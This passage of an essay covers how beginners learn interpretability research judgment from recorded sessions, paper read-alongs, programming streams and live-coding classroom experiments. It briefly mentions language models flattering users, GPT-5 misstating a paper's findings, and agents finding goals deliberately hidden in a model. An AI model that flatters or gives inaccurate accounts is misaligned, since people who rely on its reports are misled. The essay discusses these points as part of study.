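Nanda thinks his recordings show how fast a beginner should be exploring. He recommends making a new plot every few minutes to gain as much information as possible per unit of time. He also says working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. A beginner who expects a plan by the first afternoon may mistake normal progress for failure.

This pace depends on the tools. TransformerLens is meant to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible, according to the introduction to one of its demonstration notebooks. Nanda was still writing the library, then called EasyTransformer, when he recorded the session, and he used the session to try it out and create a demo. The pace also depends on the model being small, because nobody can plot the result of a training run every few minutes if each run takes two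 days.

Even in this session, the advice didn't always apply. Nanda had no finished model to examine until he got past the loss spikes, so he couldn't just move on to something more informative. He could only decide how well the training had to work before he carried on, and he seems to have accepted a fairly rough answer.

The session is less useful for learning when to abandon an approach or a problem. Nanda thinks it is fine to pick another problem after two or three dead ends, but a question this small was unlikely to lead to that many.

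### When an agent writes the code

In 2022 Nanda typed much of the code himself, with some help from Copilot, which suggests the next few lines. One viewer's only criticism was that he explained the code he wrote but not the code Copilot filled in. Nanda promised to keep this in mind and wondered whether to turn Copilot off.

Hardly anyone would suggest that now. By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers that they should make language models a core part of how they wrote code, and he credited better models with much of the improvement he had seen in his trainees. AI agents now write most research code from a description of what the researcher wants. Someone repeating the 2022 session today would probably not write the learning-rate schedule themselves, and if the loss spiked, they could ask an agent to find out why.

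This could make sessions more useful for learning research judgment. With less time spent on syntax and debugging, an hour of video could contain more decisions about what to test and what a result means. The researcher also has to put some of those decisions into words to instruct the agent. If they published these instructions with the recording, viewers could see what the researcher wanted to find out before the result came back.

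But the agent would also make decisions that the researcher used to make in front of the viewer. If someone asks it to train a two-layer transformer to predict the previous token, it has to choose the sequence length, the vocabulary size, the learning rate and whether every sequence starts with the same special token. That last choice may well affect which mechanism the model learns. When Nanda typed such settings himself, viewers could see them. In a session with an agent, they might never appear on screen unless the researcher opened the code or asked for a list.

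Checking the agent's work therefore becomes one of the main things worth watching, but it is hard to film. A viewer learns almost nothing from watching a researcher read code in silence for two minutes, and would learn more if the researcher ran tests and explained them. The previous-token task allows a good test because a one-layer model can't solve it without positional embeddings. The researcher could ask the agent to train such a model anyway. If it did well on long sequences, there would be a mistake in the setup, most likely that the agent had left the positional embeddings on. This would show the viewer how to choose a test that the model must fail if the code is right.

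Agents would also change the pace, since a researcher running several could get new plots faster than they could think about them. The number of plots would then be a poor measure of progress, and the researcher's choice of which plots to examine carefully would be the decision worth showing. Agents may take over part of that choice too. Nanda said in 2025 that they could already do basic interpretability work, including finding goals that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

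No alignment researcher appears to have published a recording from 2025 or 2026 of someone directing and checking agents through an exploratory project. Beginners who want to see how an expert does this will have to ask to sit in on a session or settle for older recordings, from when researchers still wrote most of the code themselves.

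## Paper read-alongs and what they show about expert reading

Paper read-alongs record how an expert reads other people's work, which Nanda's first exploratory session barely showed. Most people read in silence, so beginners rarely find out which pages an expert skips, which claims they doubt, which figure they think the argument depends on, or what experiment they think is missing.

### How physicists and historians read

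Charles Bazerman, who studies scientific writing, interviewed seven research physicists for *Physicists Reading Physics* (1985) and watched four of them search journals or read. They looked for whatever would change their picture of the field and seldom read a paper from start to finish. Theorists often went straight to the results of an experimental paper. When a word in a title caught their eye, the physicists looked at the article only about a quarter of the time. They rejected the others because of the rest of the title or the authors' names.

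One theorist was considering a mathematical technique for his own work and gave the paper on it five minutes, looking mainly at the equations and a table of results. The method was accurate, but only after fifteen terms of a series, and he would have preferred five. He respected the authors, and they called the method "practical and numerically stable" in their conclusion, so he spent another half hour on it. He could find no reason for their choice of series, the method needed more computing power than he had, and the examples were too simple. He dropped the paper, having decided that the authors' phrase was rather lukewarm praise, though a beginner could easily have taken it as a recommendation.

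The physicists were less sceptical than this example suggests. They took most papers outside their own specialities on trust, and only one of the seven, the head of a laboratory, criticised most of what he read. An expert's doubts in a read-along are therefore most useful when the paper is close to the expert's own work. Viewers are also unlikely to see the most common decision in Bazerman's study, which was to stop reading, because hardly anyone would record three hours on a paper they would normally drop after five minutes.

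In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high school students to think aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolutionary War, and to rank them by trustworthiness. The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students. The historians ranked an extract from a school textbook last, below a passage from a novel. One student with perfect grades ranked the textbook extract first because he thought it was "just reporting the facts".

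Wineburg thinks the students read a text for the information it contained, whereas the historians read it as something a person had written for a purpose. The historians' advantage did not come mainly from knowing more facts about the period. Two of the students beat one of the historians on a short quiz, and in an article on the American Historical Association's website Wineburg reports that the historians from other fields averaged only 35%.

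The study shows that historians check the author first, but it does not show that students would acquire the habit by watching them. The habit is simple enough that a viewer might well copy it after seeing it once or twice. Waring and Cowgill, in *Historical Thinking*, partially repeated the study but compared teachers with students, so they did not test whether the historians' advantage would reappear.

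Experts who think aloud also say things that may be wrong. Two historians took the word "peasants" in a diary entry from 1775 as a sign of class contempt. Wineburg points out that the word could just mean people who worked the land, though some writers of the time did use it as an insult. A student listening to these historians could not have known that this remark was less reliable than the others.

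### Three recordings

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) reverse engineered transformers with at most two layers. Nanda later recorded a three-hour reading of the paper, in one take and without preparation, and added his views on which results had held up. He could also mention newer work. In notes published under the paper's title, a learner, chrisg777, credits Nanda with pointing to the toy model paper on superposition, the way a network packs in more features than it seems to have room for.

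In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this video had about 30,000 views and was one of the most popular on his channel. Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes that the channel features unedited three-hour videos of Nanda reading famous papers. The view count indicates curiosity about the format, but it doesn't measure how many people watched all three hours or whether they read the next paper any better.

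*A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* covers a paper by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) about the attention heads that complete repeated phrases. Nanda read it with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning and aimed the recording at people who hadn't read the paper. The first video covers only part of the paper.

Nanda had helped write both of these papers and knew what the authors meant and where the difficulties were, so neither recording shows how he reads a stranger's work. *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* comes closer, because he had not worked on that paper and made the recording partly to understand it better. But three of its authors, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy and Alexandre Variengien, were there to answer his questions. Nanda also trimmed this recording, and said so. None of the three recordings shows an expert reading an unfamiliar paper alone,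 as a beginner usually does.

### What the paper found

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives a drink to somebody. The right last word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two names' raw scores was 3.56. A gap of that size makes "Mary" e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as "John".

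"Interpretability in the Wild" traced most of the model's ability to pick the right name to 26 attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within a layer. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer a later group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a head matters by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice and keeps the rest. When they did this to the name movers, other heads that normally did little took over the copying. They called these heads backup name movers and considered them the most surprising case of redundancy in the circuit.

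Backups can mislead researchers who use knockouts. Suppose a head adds 3 to the gap between the names, and a backup adds 2 once that head is knocked out. The gap falls by only 1, so the researcher concludes that the head is a third as important as it is.

A good reader of this paper could skip the introduction to transformers and spend the time on the plot of how much each head directly affects the answer, because the rest of the search starts there. They should be more doubtful that the circuit is complete, because Wang and colleagues never altered the MLPs in their main experiments. In early tests, the model could still do the task without any single MLP except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together. They state this gap openly and report that their circuit fails the hardest of their tests. Two of Bazerman's physicists trusted authors more for admitting such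 difficulties.

An obvious missing experiment is to try the same task on a different model. In the post that accompanies the recording, Conmy suggests GPT-Neo, which is the same size but relies on MLPs for the task. He and Variengien offer ten open questions. They mark some as hard or tractable, and say that Conmy is already working on the question of when backups occur and whether dropout causes them. Papers seldom include such estimates of difficulty, which show research judgment fairly directly.

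### Does dropout explain the backups?

Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part. In the comments under the recording, Aryaman Arora thought dropout was probably responsible for backup heads. Arora also recalled that GPT-Neo's developers had trained it without dropout, and suggested that this might be why the model was so odd. But another commenter had noticed Conmy say in the recording that GPT-Neo seemed to have some backup heads too, in which case dropout can't be the whole explanation.

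The commenters also looked into another oddity in GPT-Neo. Arora had found that the vectors it uses to represent different tokens all point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.960, against 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Another commenter suspected that every vector contained the same large constant component. The vectors had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. If the remaining parts of the vectors are unrelated to one another, the average similarity should be about 11²/11.4², or 0.93, which is what the commenter measured. After they subtracted the mean, the average similarity fell to 0.0024. One quick calculation had explained the similarity, although nobody in the thread knew why the constant was there.

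A further comment described an experiment on backups in GPT-Neo. The commenter gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten and found four heads in one layer that helped match the copies. Removing one of them made the model's predictions worse, while removing the other three made them better. But once the first head was gone, removing the other three made the predictions worse still, so they had apparently become useful in its absence. The commenter had the impression that heads still compensate without dropout, but less strongly.

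About eight months after the recording, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported the same kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. When they disabled one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, a later one contributed more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to several model families and sizes, and adds that the repair is usually incomplete. Backups can therefore form without dropout, though dropout may still make them stronger.

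The paper's description of the circuit would have taught a reader that backups exist, but someone who also watched the recording and read the comments would have found a plausible explanation and a good reason to doubt it, months before a later paper settled the point. This is a favourable example because Conmy's remark turned out to be right, and other asides in these recordings may have been wrong. Much of the useful reasoning in this case was also in the written comments under the video.

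### Alone, with the authors or in a group

An expert who hosts a read-along alone can criticize the paper as harshly as they like, and viewers see how they work out a confusing passage. If they can't work it out, they have to guess what the authors meant. An author who joins the read-along can answer immediately, and can mention unpublished results, as Conmy did. But viewers then see less of the host's reasoning, and the host may soften their criticism.

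A partner who didn't write the paper, like Frye, can ask for the steps that an author would skip as obvious. A recorded reading group with several beginners should do this even better, because viewers would hear other people's misunderstandings and the expert's corrections. But a larger group would probably cover less material, since even two people didn't finish the induction heads paper in one video.

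### Being questioned by a language model

Beginners can also read a paper with help from a language model. By September 2025 Nanda was advising them to put the paper into the model, ask for a summary and then ask questions. He had told 80,000 Hours that people who only ask for a summary are too passive, because they can't tell whether they have understood. He prefers to have the model set exercises and mark his answers, or to summarise the paper in his own words and ask what he missed. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests saying that someone else wrote the summary and wants brutal criticism. The model may then find flaws that aren't there, but he prefers that to flattery.

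Answering a language model's questions about a paper is better than watching a read-along for finding out what a particular reader hasn't understood. The questions can focus on the step that confused the reader, while a video continues whether or not the viewer is following. Answering them also requires the reader to be "constructive" in Chi and Wylie's terms, which a viewer can easily avoid. This method works for any paper, including the great majority that have no recorded read-along.

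The obvious danger is that a model can explain something fluently and get it wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 about the circuit in GPT-2 small. GPT-5 described the task correctly but credited the work to Anthropic, an error that Wineburg's historians might have caught by checking the source. It also wrote that the S-inhibition heads directly lower the score of the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads act on the name movers' attention. A beginner would probably not notice the difference. If they planned an experiment around GPT-5's version, they would look for a direct effect on the output and could wrongly conclude that these heads hardly matter. GPT-5 seems to have answered from memory, and it is no longer a current model. A newer model given the paper should do much better.

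Read-alongs would still have two advantages over a model that makes no mistakes. Viewers hear what the expert notices without having to ask, while someone questioning a model has to know what to ask, or at least remember to ask which claims to doubt. Authors can also reveal things that aren't in the paper. This second advantage has shrunk, because an AI agent could now test GPT-Neo for backup heads instead of relying on Conmy's remark, but it would still have no access to what the authors tried and never wrote down.

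No experiment seems to have compared watching a read-along with being questioned by a model. Where a recording exists, a reader could do both by listing their own doubts about the paper, watching to see which ones the expert shares, and then having a model question them on the parts they still can't explain.

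## What makers and viewers report

Nobody appears to have surveyed the viewers of alignment walkthroughs or measured what they learned. The direct testimony is a few forum comments and the makers' own remarks. But researchers have interviewed programmers who stream their work, their viewers, and instructors who use live coding (writing a program in front of students instead of showing them finished code). These people face many of the same problems as a researcher who records an exploratory session, although the instructors usually know the answer before they start.

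### Ten comments on a forum

Nanda's post about his first exploratory session drew only ten comments on the Alignment Forum, several of them his own replies. A group of five who watched it together wrote that they'd had a lot of fun pausing to predict the next step, and asked for a second part. They didn't mention how often they were right. If they had written their guesses down, they could have checked whether their guesses improved by the end, although some of any improvement would have come from getting to know one small model.

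Another viewer wrote that watching Nanda had helped them think about experiment design and notice mistakes in their own work. When Nanda asked for details, they explained that they had been plotting matrices and multiplying weights with no theory of how the network did its task. Some of the plots looked interesting, but they never knew what to ask next. This is the best testimony about alignment walkthroughs, because it concerns research judgment and the viewer describes a specific bad habit. It would be stronger if the viewer had later reported whether their next experiment went better.

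Nanda thought the viewer had learned only part of the lesson. He replied that forming hypotheses helps but is much easier for someone who already has some feel for the problem, and that sometimes nobody could guess the answer in advance. For example, he had not expected a network to use trigonometry to do modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Nanda could correct this viewer because they had posted a comment, but he could not correct viewers who drew the same conclusion without saying so.

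The same viewer made the thread's only criticism of the format, the complaint about unexplained Copilot code. The lack of other criticism is weak evidence that viewers were satisfied, since people who get bored and stop watching seldom come back to explain why.

Reports about the paper read-alongs are more positive, but they concern understanding more than judgment. When he posted *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Nanda warned that it could be a waste of time if it wasn't clear enough. He later told The Inside View that several people had read the paper without making sense of it, then followed it easily with the recording. They may well be right, but people who give a video's maker feedback are probably the ones who liked it. The interviewer said he had listened to another of Nanda's recordings at the gym, and Nanda replied that he had made it a video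 because of all the diagrams.

### Why people record themselves

Nanda says he got the idea for his read-alongs from Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who had filmed himself reading a paper and playing with its interactive graphics. Cammarata found that people liked the video and that it took far less effort than writing the paper. Nanda recorded his own first read-along in a call booth on his laptop's microphone, finishing at three in the morning. He later preferred to read with a partner because he kept appointments but tended to put off recording alone.

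His exploratory sessions also helped him get work done. He told The Inside View in 2023 that it was "a great productivity hack" to announce that he would do research for several hours on an open Zoom call and record it. By then he had published seven hours of these recordings and had another 16 unreleased.

Matuschak had a similar experience in three long streams, in which he wrote about his disagreement with a book, read a review paper and built a software prototype. He found it surprisingly easy to stay on task for more than five hours, whereas he normally has to keep refocusing. He also enjoyed having a video to show at the end of the day, but he considers that enjoyment dangerous. His projects take a long time, so a day's work rarely produces anything he can show, and publishing a video could become a substitute for progress.

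Streaming does not necessarily make work faster, even when it improves focus. For *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2019) watched about 20 hours of archived streams, made up of ten sessions by seven programmers, and received survey answers from five of the seven. Two programmers said while streaming that they usually did the same work faster offline, and one of these said he kept going only because people told him they liked it. The programmers also streamed to share knowledge, have company and become better known, and one heard from a Google recruiter as a result.

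Makers keep recording for many other reasons, so their persistence is poor evidence that viewers learn. Making the recordings doesn't always raise the maker's confidence. *Experiences Using Live Streaming as an Informal Learning Tool* (Kokinda, Boyer and Rodeghero, 2025) describes an undergraduate course in which students streamed their own programming projects every week. The students' ratings of their own abilities fell slightly, perhaps because they discovered how much they didn't know. The ratings don't show whether their programming got better or worse.

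Recording also has drawbacks that may help explain why so few alignment researchers do it. Chen, Lasecki and Dong (2020), in *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming*, interviewed 14 streamers and 12 viewers. All the streamers worried about revealing personal information, and one estimated that a password, access key or other secret leaked about once every six hours of streaming. Three who used their employers' products on stream found it hard to keep company information confidential. A researcher at a leading AI company would probably find it harder. Four of the six non-male streamers said their biggest concern was gender-related harassment, which none of the eight men mentioned.

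### Thinking and talking at the same time

Matuschak felt obliged to narrate because he thought the videos would be much less useful without narration. But he couldn't ruminate while talking, so when he got stuck he had to switch between the two. Explaining why he was confused sometimes cleared up the confusion. But he found that trying to put unformed thoughts into words could damage them.

The programmers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study often went silent while working out what might be causing a bug. One said that when he concentrates on code, he may forget about the camera and stop explaining his thinking clearly. A teaching assistant in another study could talk while typing in a high school class but saw no chance of doing so with university-level code, so he explained first and typed afterwards. These accounts suggest that people narrate less as the work gets harder. A recording may therefore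 explain an expert's easy decisions quite well but leave out much of the reasoning behind the hard ones.

Experts also leave decisions unexplained when they aren't stuck. For *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming* (Drosos and Guo, 2021), two researchers watched 20 archived streams as if they were the streamers' apprentices. In one, a data scientist exploring football results ran quickly through several plots without saying why he had chosen them over others. This is a serious gap, because what to plot next is one of the decisions viewers see most often in an exploratory session. Drosos and Guo think such choices are easier for an expert to recognise than to turn into rules.

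But they also found useful unplanned moments. The same data scientist noticed a score of 13–0, suspected an error in the data and looked up the match in the news. In another stream, the presenter explained why she spent so long chasing missing records: without that step, a researcher might publish before discovering that 20 million people were absent from the data. Textbooks give similar advice, but here the viewer also sees what prompted it. Drosos and Guo judged the recordings themselves and didn't test whether viewers picked up the habits.

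When Matuschak got stuck on stream, he also felt pressure to give up or change his approach much sooner than usual. Sometimes this helped. But he has often solved problems by persisting for hours or even weeks, so a viewer who used his streams to judge when to abandon an idea could learn to quit too early. Nanda may not have had the same problem in his recordings, since he thinks moving on quickly is right for small projects anyway.

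### Instructors under pressure

Matuschak also felt vaguely that he was performing. He considers this bad for creative work because it could make him avoid anything hard, strange or unfamiliar, but he thought he might get used to it. Two studies of live coding suggest that people partly get used to it.

For *I Feel Like I'm Teaching in a Gladiator Ring*, Berger, Weintrop and Elmqvist (2025) interviewed two instructors, seven teaching assistants and six students at an American public university. The title comes from an instructor who faced 200 seats rising in front of him and called it the most terrifying experience he had ever had. Both instructors and one teaching assistant said the stress eased with practice.

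Su and Wang (2025), in *Live Coding in Programming Classes*, interviewed five teaching assistants and observed and interviewed four lecturers, though their participant table lists only three. They first tried to reproduce live coding in a laboratory by having people solve a problem while explaining it to the researchers. Without a real class, the participants felt little stress and did hardly any debugging, so Su and Wang went to real lectures. All the lecturers except the most experienced rated live coding as more mentally demanding than ordinary teaching.

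Instructors cope mainly by preparing. For advanced topics, seven of the eight people in Su and Wang's table wrote out full solutions before class. They still made unintended mistakes when students' questions took them off the script or they strayed from it themselves. One lecturer also made deliberate mistakes to keep students' attention, but only in simple code, where he was sure he could recover. Alignment researchers can't write out the solution before an exploratory session because they don't know it yet, but they can record without an audience, as Nanda did for his first read-along. That should reduce stage fright, although they still know people will watch later.

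Live coding is stressful because it is improvised, but instructors and students also value the improvisation. A student told Berger and colleagues that an instructor's mistakes were good examples of what not to do, and that he wouldn't see them if the instructor wrote the code beforehand. One instructor said his best classes were those in which he asked students what to do next, tried a suggestion and, if it failed, asked how to adjust it. Two teaching assistants also mentioned asking for predictions or suggestions. An instructor can't question people watching a recording, so they have to stop the video themselves, as the group of five did.

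Two of Su and Wang's teaching assistants reported that students seemed to imitate what they were shown. One showed students how he made unreadable code readable and noticed that their next assignments followed the same practices. The other saw students pay more attention to formatting and spacing. Teachers can easily see what they hope to see, but these reports at least describe what students did afterwards. Students can copy coding conventions like these directly, but choosing a good experiment is much harder to copy. Su and Wang acknowledge that studies have not conclusively shown that live coding improves measurable learning.

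### What a live audience does

In *Watch Me Code* (2018), the first substantial academic study of programming streams, Faas and colleagues observed nine streamers and interviewed five streamers and four viewers. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found that streamers and viewers mentored one another during and outside the streams.

Alaboudi and LaToza counted some of this help. In 20 hours, watchers reported three bugs and helped to fix another four. In one case, a programmer had tested several wrong explanations for a fault before a watcher asked whether he had forgotten to copy a folder. He doubted it but checked, and the watcher was right. Watchers and streamers also exchanged tips 38 times, in both directions. But most people only watched. In one session with more than 50 watchers, just 12 wrote in the chat. Ordinary streams may well be quieter, because Alaboudi and LaToza selected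 only sessions in which watchers and streamer interacted.

A live viewer might have spotted the learning-rate bug in Nanda's session and saved him much of the 15 minutes he spent on loss spikes. His model would have been better trained, but later viewers would not have seen how he behaved when he didn't know what was wrong. A live audience can also take over decisions that would have been worth watching the researcher make. When somebody posted a link or suggested a library, the programmers almost always stopped to look at it. Some viewers interrupted with questions that were unrelated to the task or that the streamer had already answered.

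Large audiences make conversation difficult. In *The Other Side of the Screen*, Kokinda and Boyer (2025) surveyed 39 viewers of software and game development streams (37 according to their methods section) and interviewed nine. One interviewee was active in a streamer's Discord community when it had about 5,000 members, but could not keep up once it grew to around a million. Another preferred small streams because talking to a popular streamer felt like shouting into the void.

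### Live or recorded

Recordings have one large advantage over live streams for learning judgment, because viewers can pause them. Someone who pauses a live stream to predict the next result soon falls behind. Viewers told Chen and colleagues that they got lost when they stopped to look something up or when the streamer moved too fast, and that they didn't like to interrupt. They also found it hard to choose a live stream, since they couldn't skip ahead as they could in a recording. One viewer described realising 20 minutes in, when the coding started, that the topic didn't interest them.

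Viewers of a recording can't ask the presenter why they did something. Recorded questions from the live audience partly make up for this, and some of the viewers in Chen and colleagues' study watched archived streams for those questions. Six of the 12 had gone back to a recording after attending the live version. One used the live stream as an introduction to a topic, then used the recording to break it down and plan what to study. Seven said it was often hard to find the part they wanted because the streamer had not planned the session and there was no timetable. AI models can now produce a usable index from a transcript, so this should be much less of a problem than it was in 2020.

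One viewer in the same study complained that people edit their videos so heavily that the program seems to have been written in a single pass, with no mistakes and nothing looked up. Another was disappointed when a streamer pasted in code written earlier. One streamer similarly compared prepared videos to a performance that can be reshot. Half of the 14 streamers preferred streaming because prepared videos took too long or were too tedious to make.

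Nanda's open Zoom calls seem like a good compromise. A few people can ask questions during the call, and everyone else can watch the recording at their own pace.

### Feeling taught

Over half of the viewers in Kokinda and Boyer's survey said they had used something from a stream directly in their own work. A third said they hadn't, and the rest were unsure or couldn't remember. In Chen and colleagues' interviews, most viewers were satisfied with the streams they had watched in full, but only a few had directly applied the techniques in their daily work. The two results may not conflict, because a viewer who had used something from a stream only once could truthfully answer yes to the survey.

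Neither group was typical of people who click on a programming stream. Chen and colleagues accepted only viewers who had watched at least once a month for half a year and had often stayed for more than half an hour. Kokinda and Boyer recruited partly through streamers' own communities, and 72.5% of their respondents said they were active in chat. Alaboudi and LaToza give numbers for only one session, in which fewer than a quarter of the viewers wrote a message, but this suggests that Kokinda and Boyer's survey reached many more enthusiasts than a random sample would have.

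When Kokinda and Boyer asked these enthusiasts to rank their motives for watching, contact with the streamer and the community came first, closely followed by enjoyment. One respondent kept a stream running on a second monitor while working alone because it felt like having other developers in the room. Since many of these viewers were not watching mainly to learn, hours of viewing are a poor measure of study.

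Some viewers did value the thinking behind the work. One interviewee described a favourite stream as a kind of mentorship, because the streamer thinks out loud and viewers hear the reasons for his decisions. Matuschak is more doubtful. People have told him they learned from his stream about writing notes, and he can half believe it, but he wonders how far they are deluding themselves and how much insight anyone gets per minute. Watching a skill can also make people more confident without making them any better at it, and those viewers would probably give the same enthusiastic reports as viewers who had learned.

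A survey of alignment viewers would be easy to run, because Nanda could link to it under his videos. It could measure how many people finish the videos, how many pause to make predictions and which decisions they remember. But to find out whether the videos had improved viewers' judgment, somebody would have to compare the experiments they chose afterwards with those chosen by similar people who hadn't watched.

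## Classroom experiments comparing live coding with finished code

Nobody appears to have made that comparison for research walkthroughs, but computer science teachers have made a similar one for live coding. In their experiments, one group of students watches the instructor write each example program while thinking aloud. The other group sees the finished version and hears the instructor explain it. The rest of the course is the same for both groups, so if the live-coding students end up programming better, it is probably because they saw the programs being written.

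Classroom experiments comparing live coding with finished code are the closest test of whether watching an expert make decisions improves the viewer's own. The comparison is demanding because the students who see finished code also get a good explanation of it. Someone deciding whether to watch a research walkthrough has a similar choice, since they could usually spend the same hours on the paper or the code.

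### One instructor, two lecture sections

*An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1* (Shah, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes the most thorough of these experiments, run in an introductory Python course at the University of California, San Diego. The 538 students chose among three lecture sections when they enrolled, without knowing that the sections would differ. The same instructor taught two of them. In one, the instructor showed finished programs on slides and annotated them by hand, for example with a table of how a variable changed during a loop. In the other, the instructor wrote the programs in small pieces, gave reasons for each piece, and sometimes made a deliberate error to show how to find and fix it.

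The researchers had permission to use data from 110 live-coding students and 115 finished-code students. Just under half of each group had programmed before, and the two groups' average entry grades were almost identical. The course had 14 compulsory 80-minute lectures, and code examples took up about half of the time, so the live-coding students could watch an expert write code for about nine hours. That is slightly more than the seven hours of exploratory sessions that Nanda had published by 2023.

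Shah and colleagues saved a copy of each student's code every time the student ran it, because exam marks alone wouldn't show whether students had adopted the instructor's way of working. They focused on nine supervised tasks lasting 10 to 40 minutes, in which students couldn't get help from a partner, a tutor or the internet.

They used software to calculate two main scores from these logs. The Measure of Incremental Development shows whether a student builds a program in manageable steps, and lower scores are better. The score is low if a student adds a few lines, gets them working and then adds a few more, and high if the student writes a large block at once and then struggles to make it run. In earlier tests, it had agreed with instructors' judgments 80–85% of the time. Repeated Error Density shows how long a student stays stuck on one type of error. It is zero if the student never makes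 the error or fixes it by the next run, and it rises when the same error keeps coming back.

They also counted how often students added print statements, which display a variable's value while the program runs. The instructor regularly used these to look for bugs during live coding.

| Measure | Live coding | Finished code |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental development, one-function tasks (lower is better) | 1.45 | 1.56 |
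| Incremental development, two-function tasks (lower is better) | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| Repeated syntax errors (lower is better) | 0.177 | 0.176 |
| New print statements per run | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| Students who solved the debugging task | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| Students who solved the final 40-minute task | 64.6% | 57.3% |
| Midterm exam (out of 100) | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| Final exam (out of 100) | 78.8 | 79.4 |

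None of these differences is statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. The groups also did about equally well on weekly assignments and on questions that required them to trace, explain or write code.

The print statements are the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that viewers pick up habits by watching. Students in both groups added a new one only about once every 15 runs, so the live-coding group could have imitated the instructor much more often. Most of the tasks also came straight after a demonstration. Adding a print statement is a simple, visible habit that students saw repeatedly, and it should be much easier to copy than a sense of which experiment to run next. However, some of the tasks may have been too short to need it.

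### What the students noticed

In a survey halfway through the course, the live-coding students mentioned the instructor's reasoning, step-by-step writing and debugging more often than the finished-code students did. The finished-code students more often said that the examples helped them understand the code.

But 18% of the live-coding students who answered wanted the instructor to slow down, compared with 2% of the others. In the final course evaluations, they were also significantly less likely to agree that the lectures held their attention or made it easy to take notes. Typing code takes time, and both sections had to cover the same material in 80 minutes. According to Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper, Watkins and colleagues needed more than twice as long to teach the same material by live coding in a lab session without a fixed length. Because live coding can take this much longer, equal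 learning counts against it.

### How much these results rule out

On the final exam, the live-coding group scored 0.6 points lower on average, a difference that isn't statistically significant but may still be real. Given how much individual scores varied, the 95% confidence interval for the true effect runs from about 5.6 points worse to 4.4 points better, so a large benefit for exam results is unlikely.

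The result of the debugging task is much less certain. Students had 10 minutes to find a fault in a program that ran but gave the wrong answer. In the live-coding group, 21 of 81 succeeded, compared with 11 of 78 in the other group. The interval for the difference runs from slightly below zero to about 24 percentage points in favour of live coding. The experimenters would have needed nearly 180 students in each group, more than twice as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size they saw.

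This task is also the most like research, because the student has to guess a cause and choose a way to check it. But it was a single exercise that didn't count towards the grade, and dozens of comparisons will probably produce one or two promising results by chance. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more students, but it is too weak to show that live coding teaches debugging.

The same group had already run a similar experiment online, comparing 91 live-coding students with 108 who saw finished code (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of a Remote Live-Coding Pedagogy on Student Programming Processes*). The live-coding group did very slightly better on all five measures of programming process and very slightly worse on assignments, both exams and the overall grade, but again no difference was significant. This experiment was weaker because students could do the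 assignments in pairs and almost everyone kept their camera off during lectures, so nobody knew who was watching.

In the fifth week, the instructor also taught both groups directly how to build programs in small steps and debug with print statements. That lecture may have wiped out any advantage the live-coding group had. If so, an hour of direct advice did as much as weeks of demonstration. Researchers may do better to write down the habits they know matter and use recordings for those they can't describe or haven't noticed. The experiment doesn't show that the lecture worked, though, because every student got it.

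### A better project and a lighter mental load

Marc Rubin's 2013 study, the first controlled comparison, found the best result for live coding. Rubin used live coding in two sections of an introductory C++ course and finished code in two others. According to *Role of Live-coding in Learning Introductory Programming* (Soosai Raj, Patel and colleagues, 2018), the live-coding students did significantly better on the final project, and Rubin concluded that live coding might prepare students for large assignments by teaching habits such as repeated testing. The two groups scored similarly on exams and ordinary assignments.

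Shah and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because their longest supervised task took only 40 minutes. A student can write two short functions without much planning, but in a large project a poor early choice causes trouble for days. If live coding teaches planning, the benefit should appear in a project. But Rubin didn't record how the students worked, so the explanation about testing is a guess. A human marker scored the projects for clarity as well as correctness, so students may have scored higher partly because they copied the instructor's neat style.

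In 2020, Soosai Raj and colleagues ran a stronger experiment with 180 students in a data structures course in India. They assigned students to the two groups at random, which made it less likely that the groups differed from the start. The live-coding students reported less extraneous cognitive load, the mental effort of coping with distractions or a confusing presentation rather than with the subject itself. This makes sense, because students know where to look when code appears line by line. But they learned no more than the others. Their scores improved slightly less from the first test to the last, though the difference was not significant.

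A lighter load therefore didn't lead to more learning, and neither did greater engagement in a 2025 report from another American university. *Live coding prompts engagement, but not necessarily grades* describes an introductory course that the same instructor taught in two consecutive quarters, once with live coding and once without. The live-coding quarter had more interaction, and students believed that live coding helped them learn, but assignment scores, exam scores and final grades did not differ significantly between the two quarters.

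Studies with other designs found similar results. Shannon and Summet used both methods to teach the same students, for example covering `while` loops with one and `for` loops with the other, and found no significant difference in test scores. *Live But Not Active* (2025) compared plain live coding with finished code in sessions for more than 100 students and also found no significant difference in learning. The live-coding students were much more likely to type the code themselves, but they were no more engaged in other ways.

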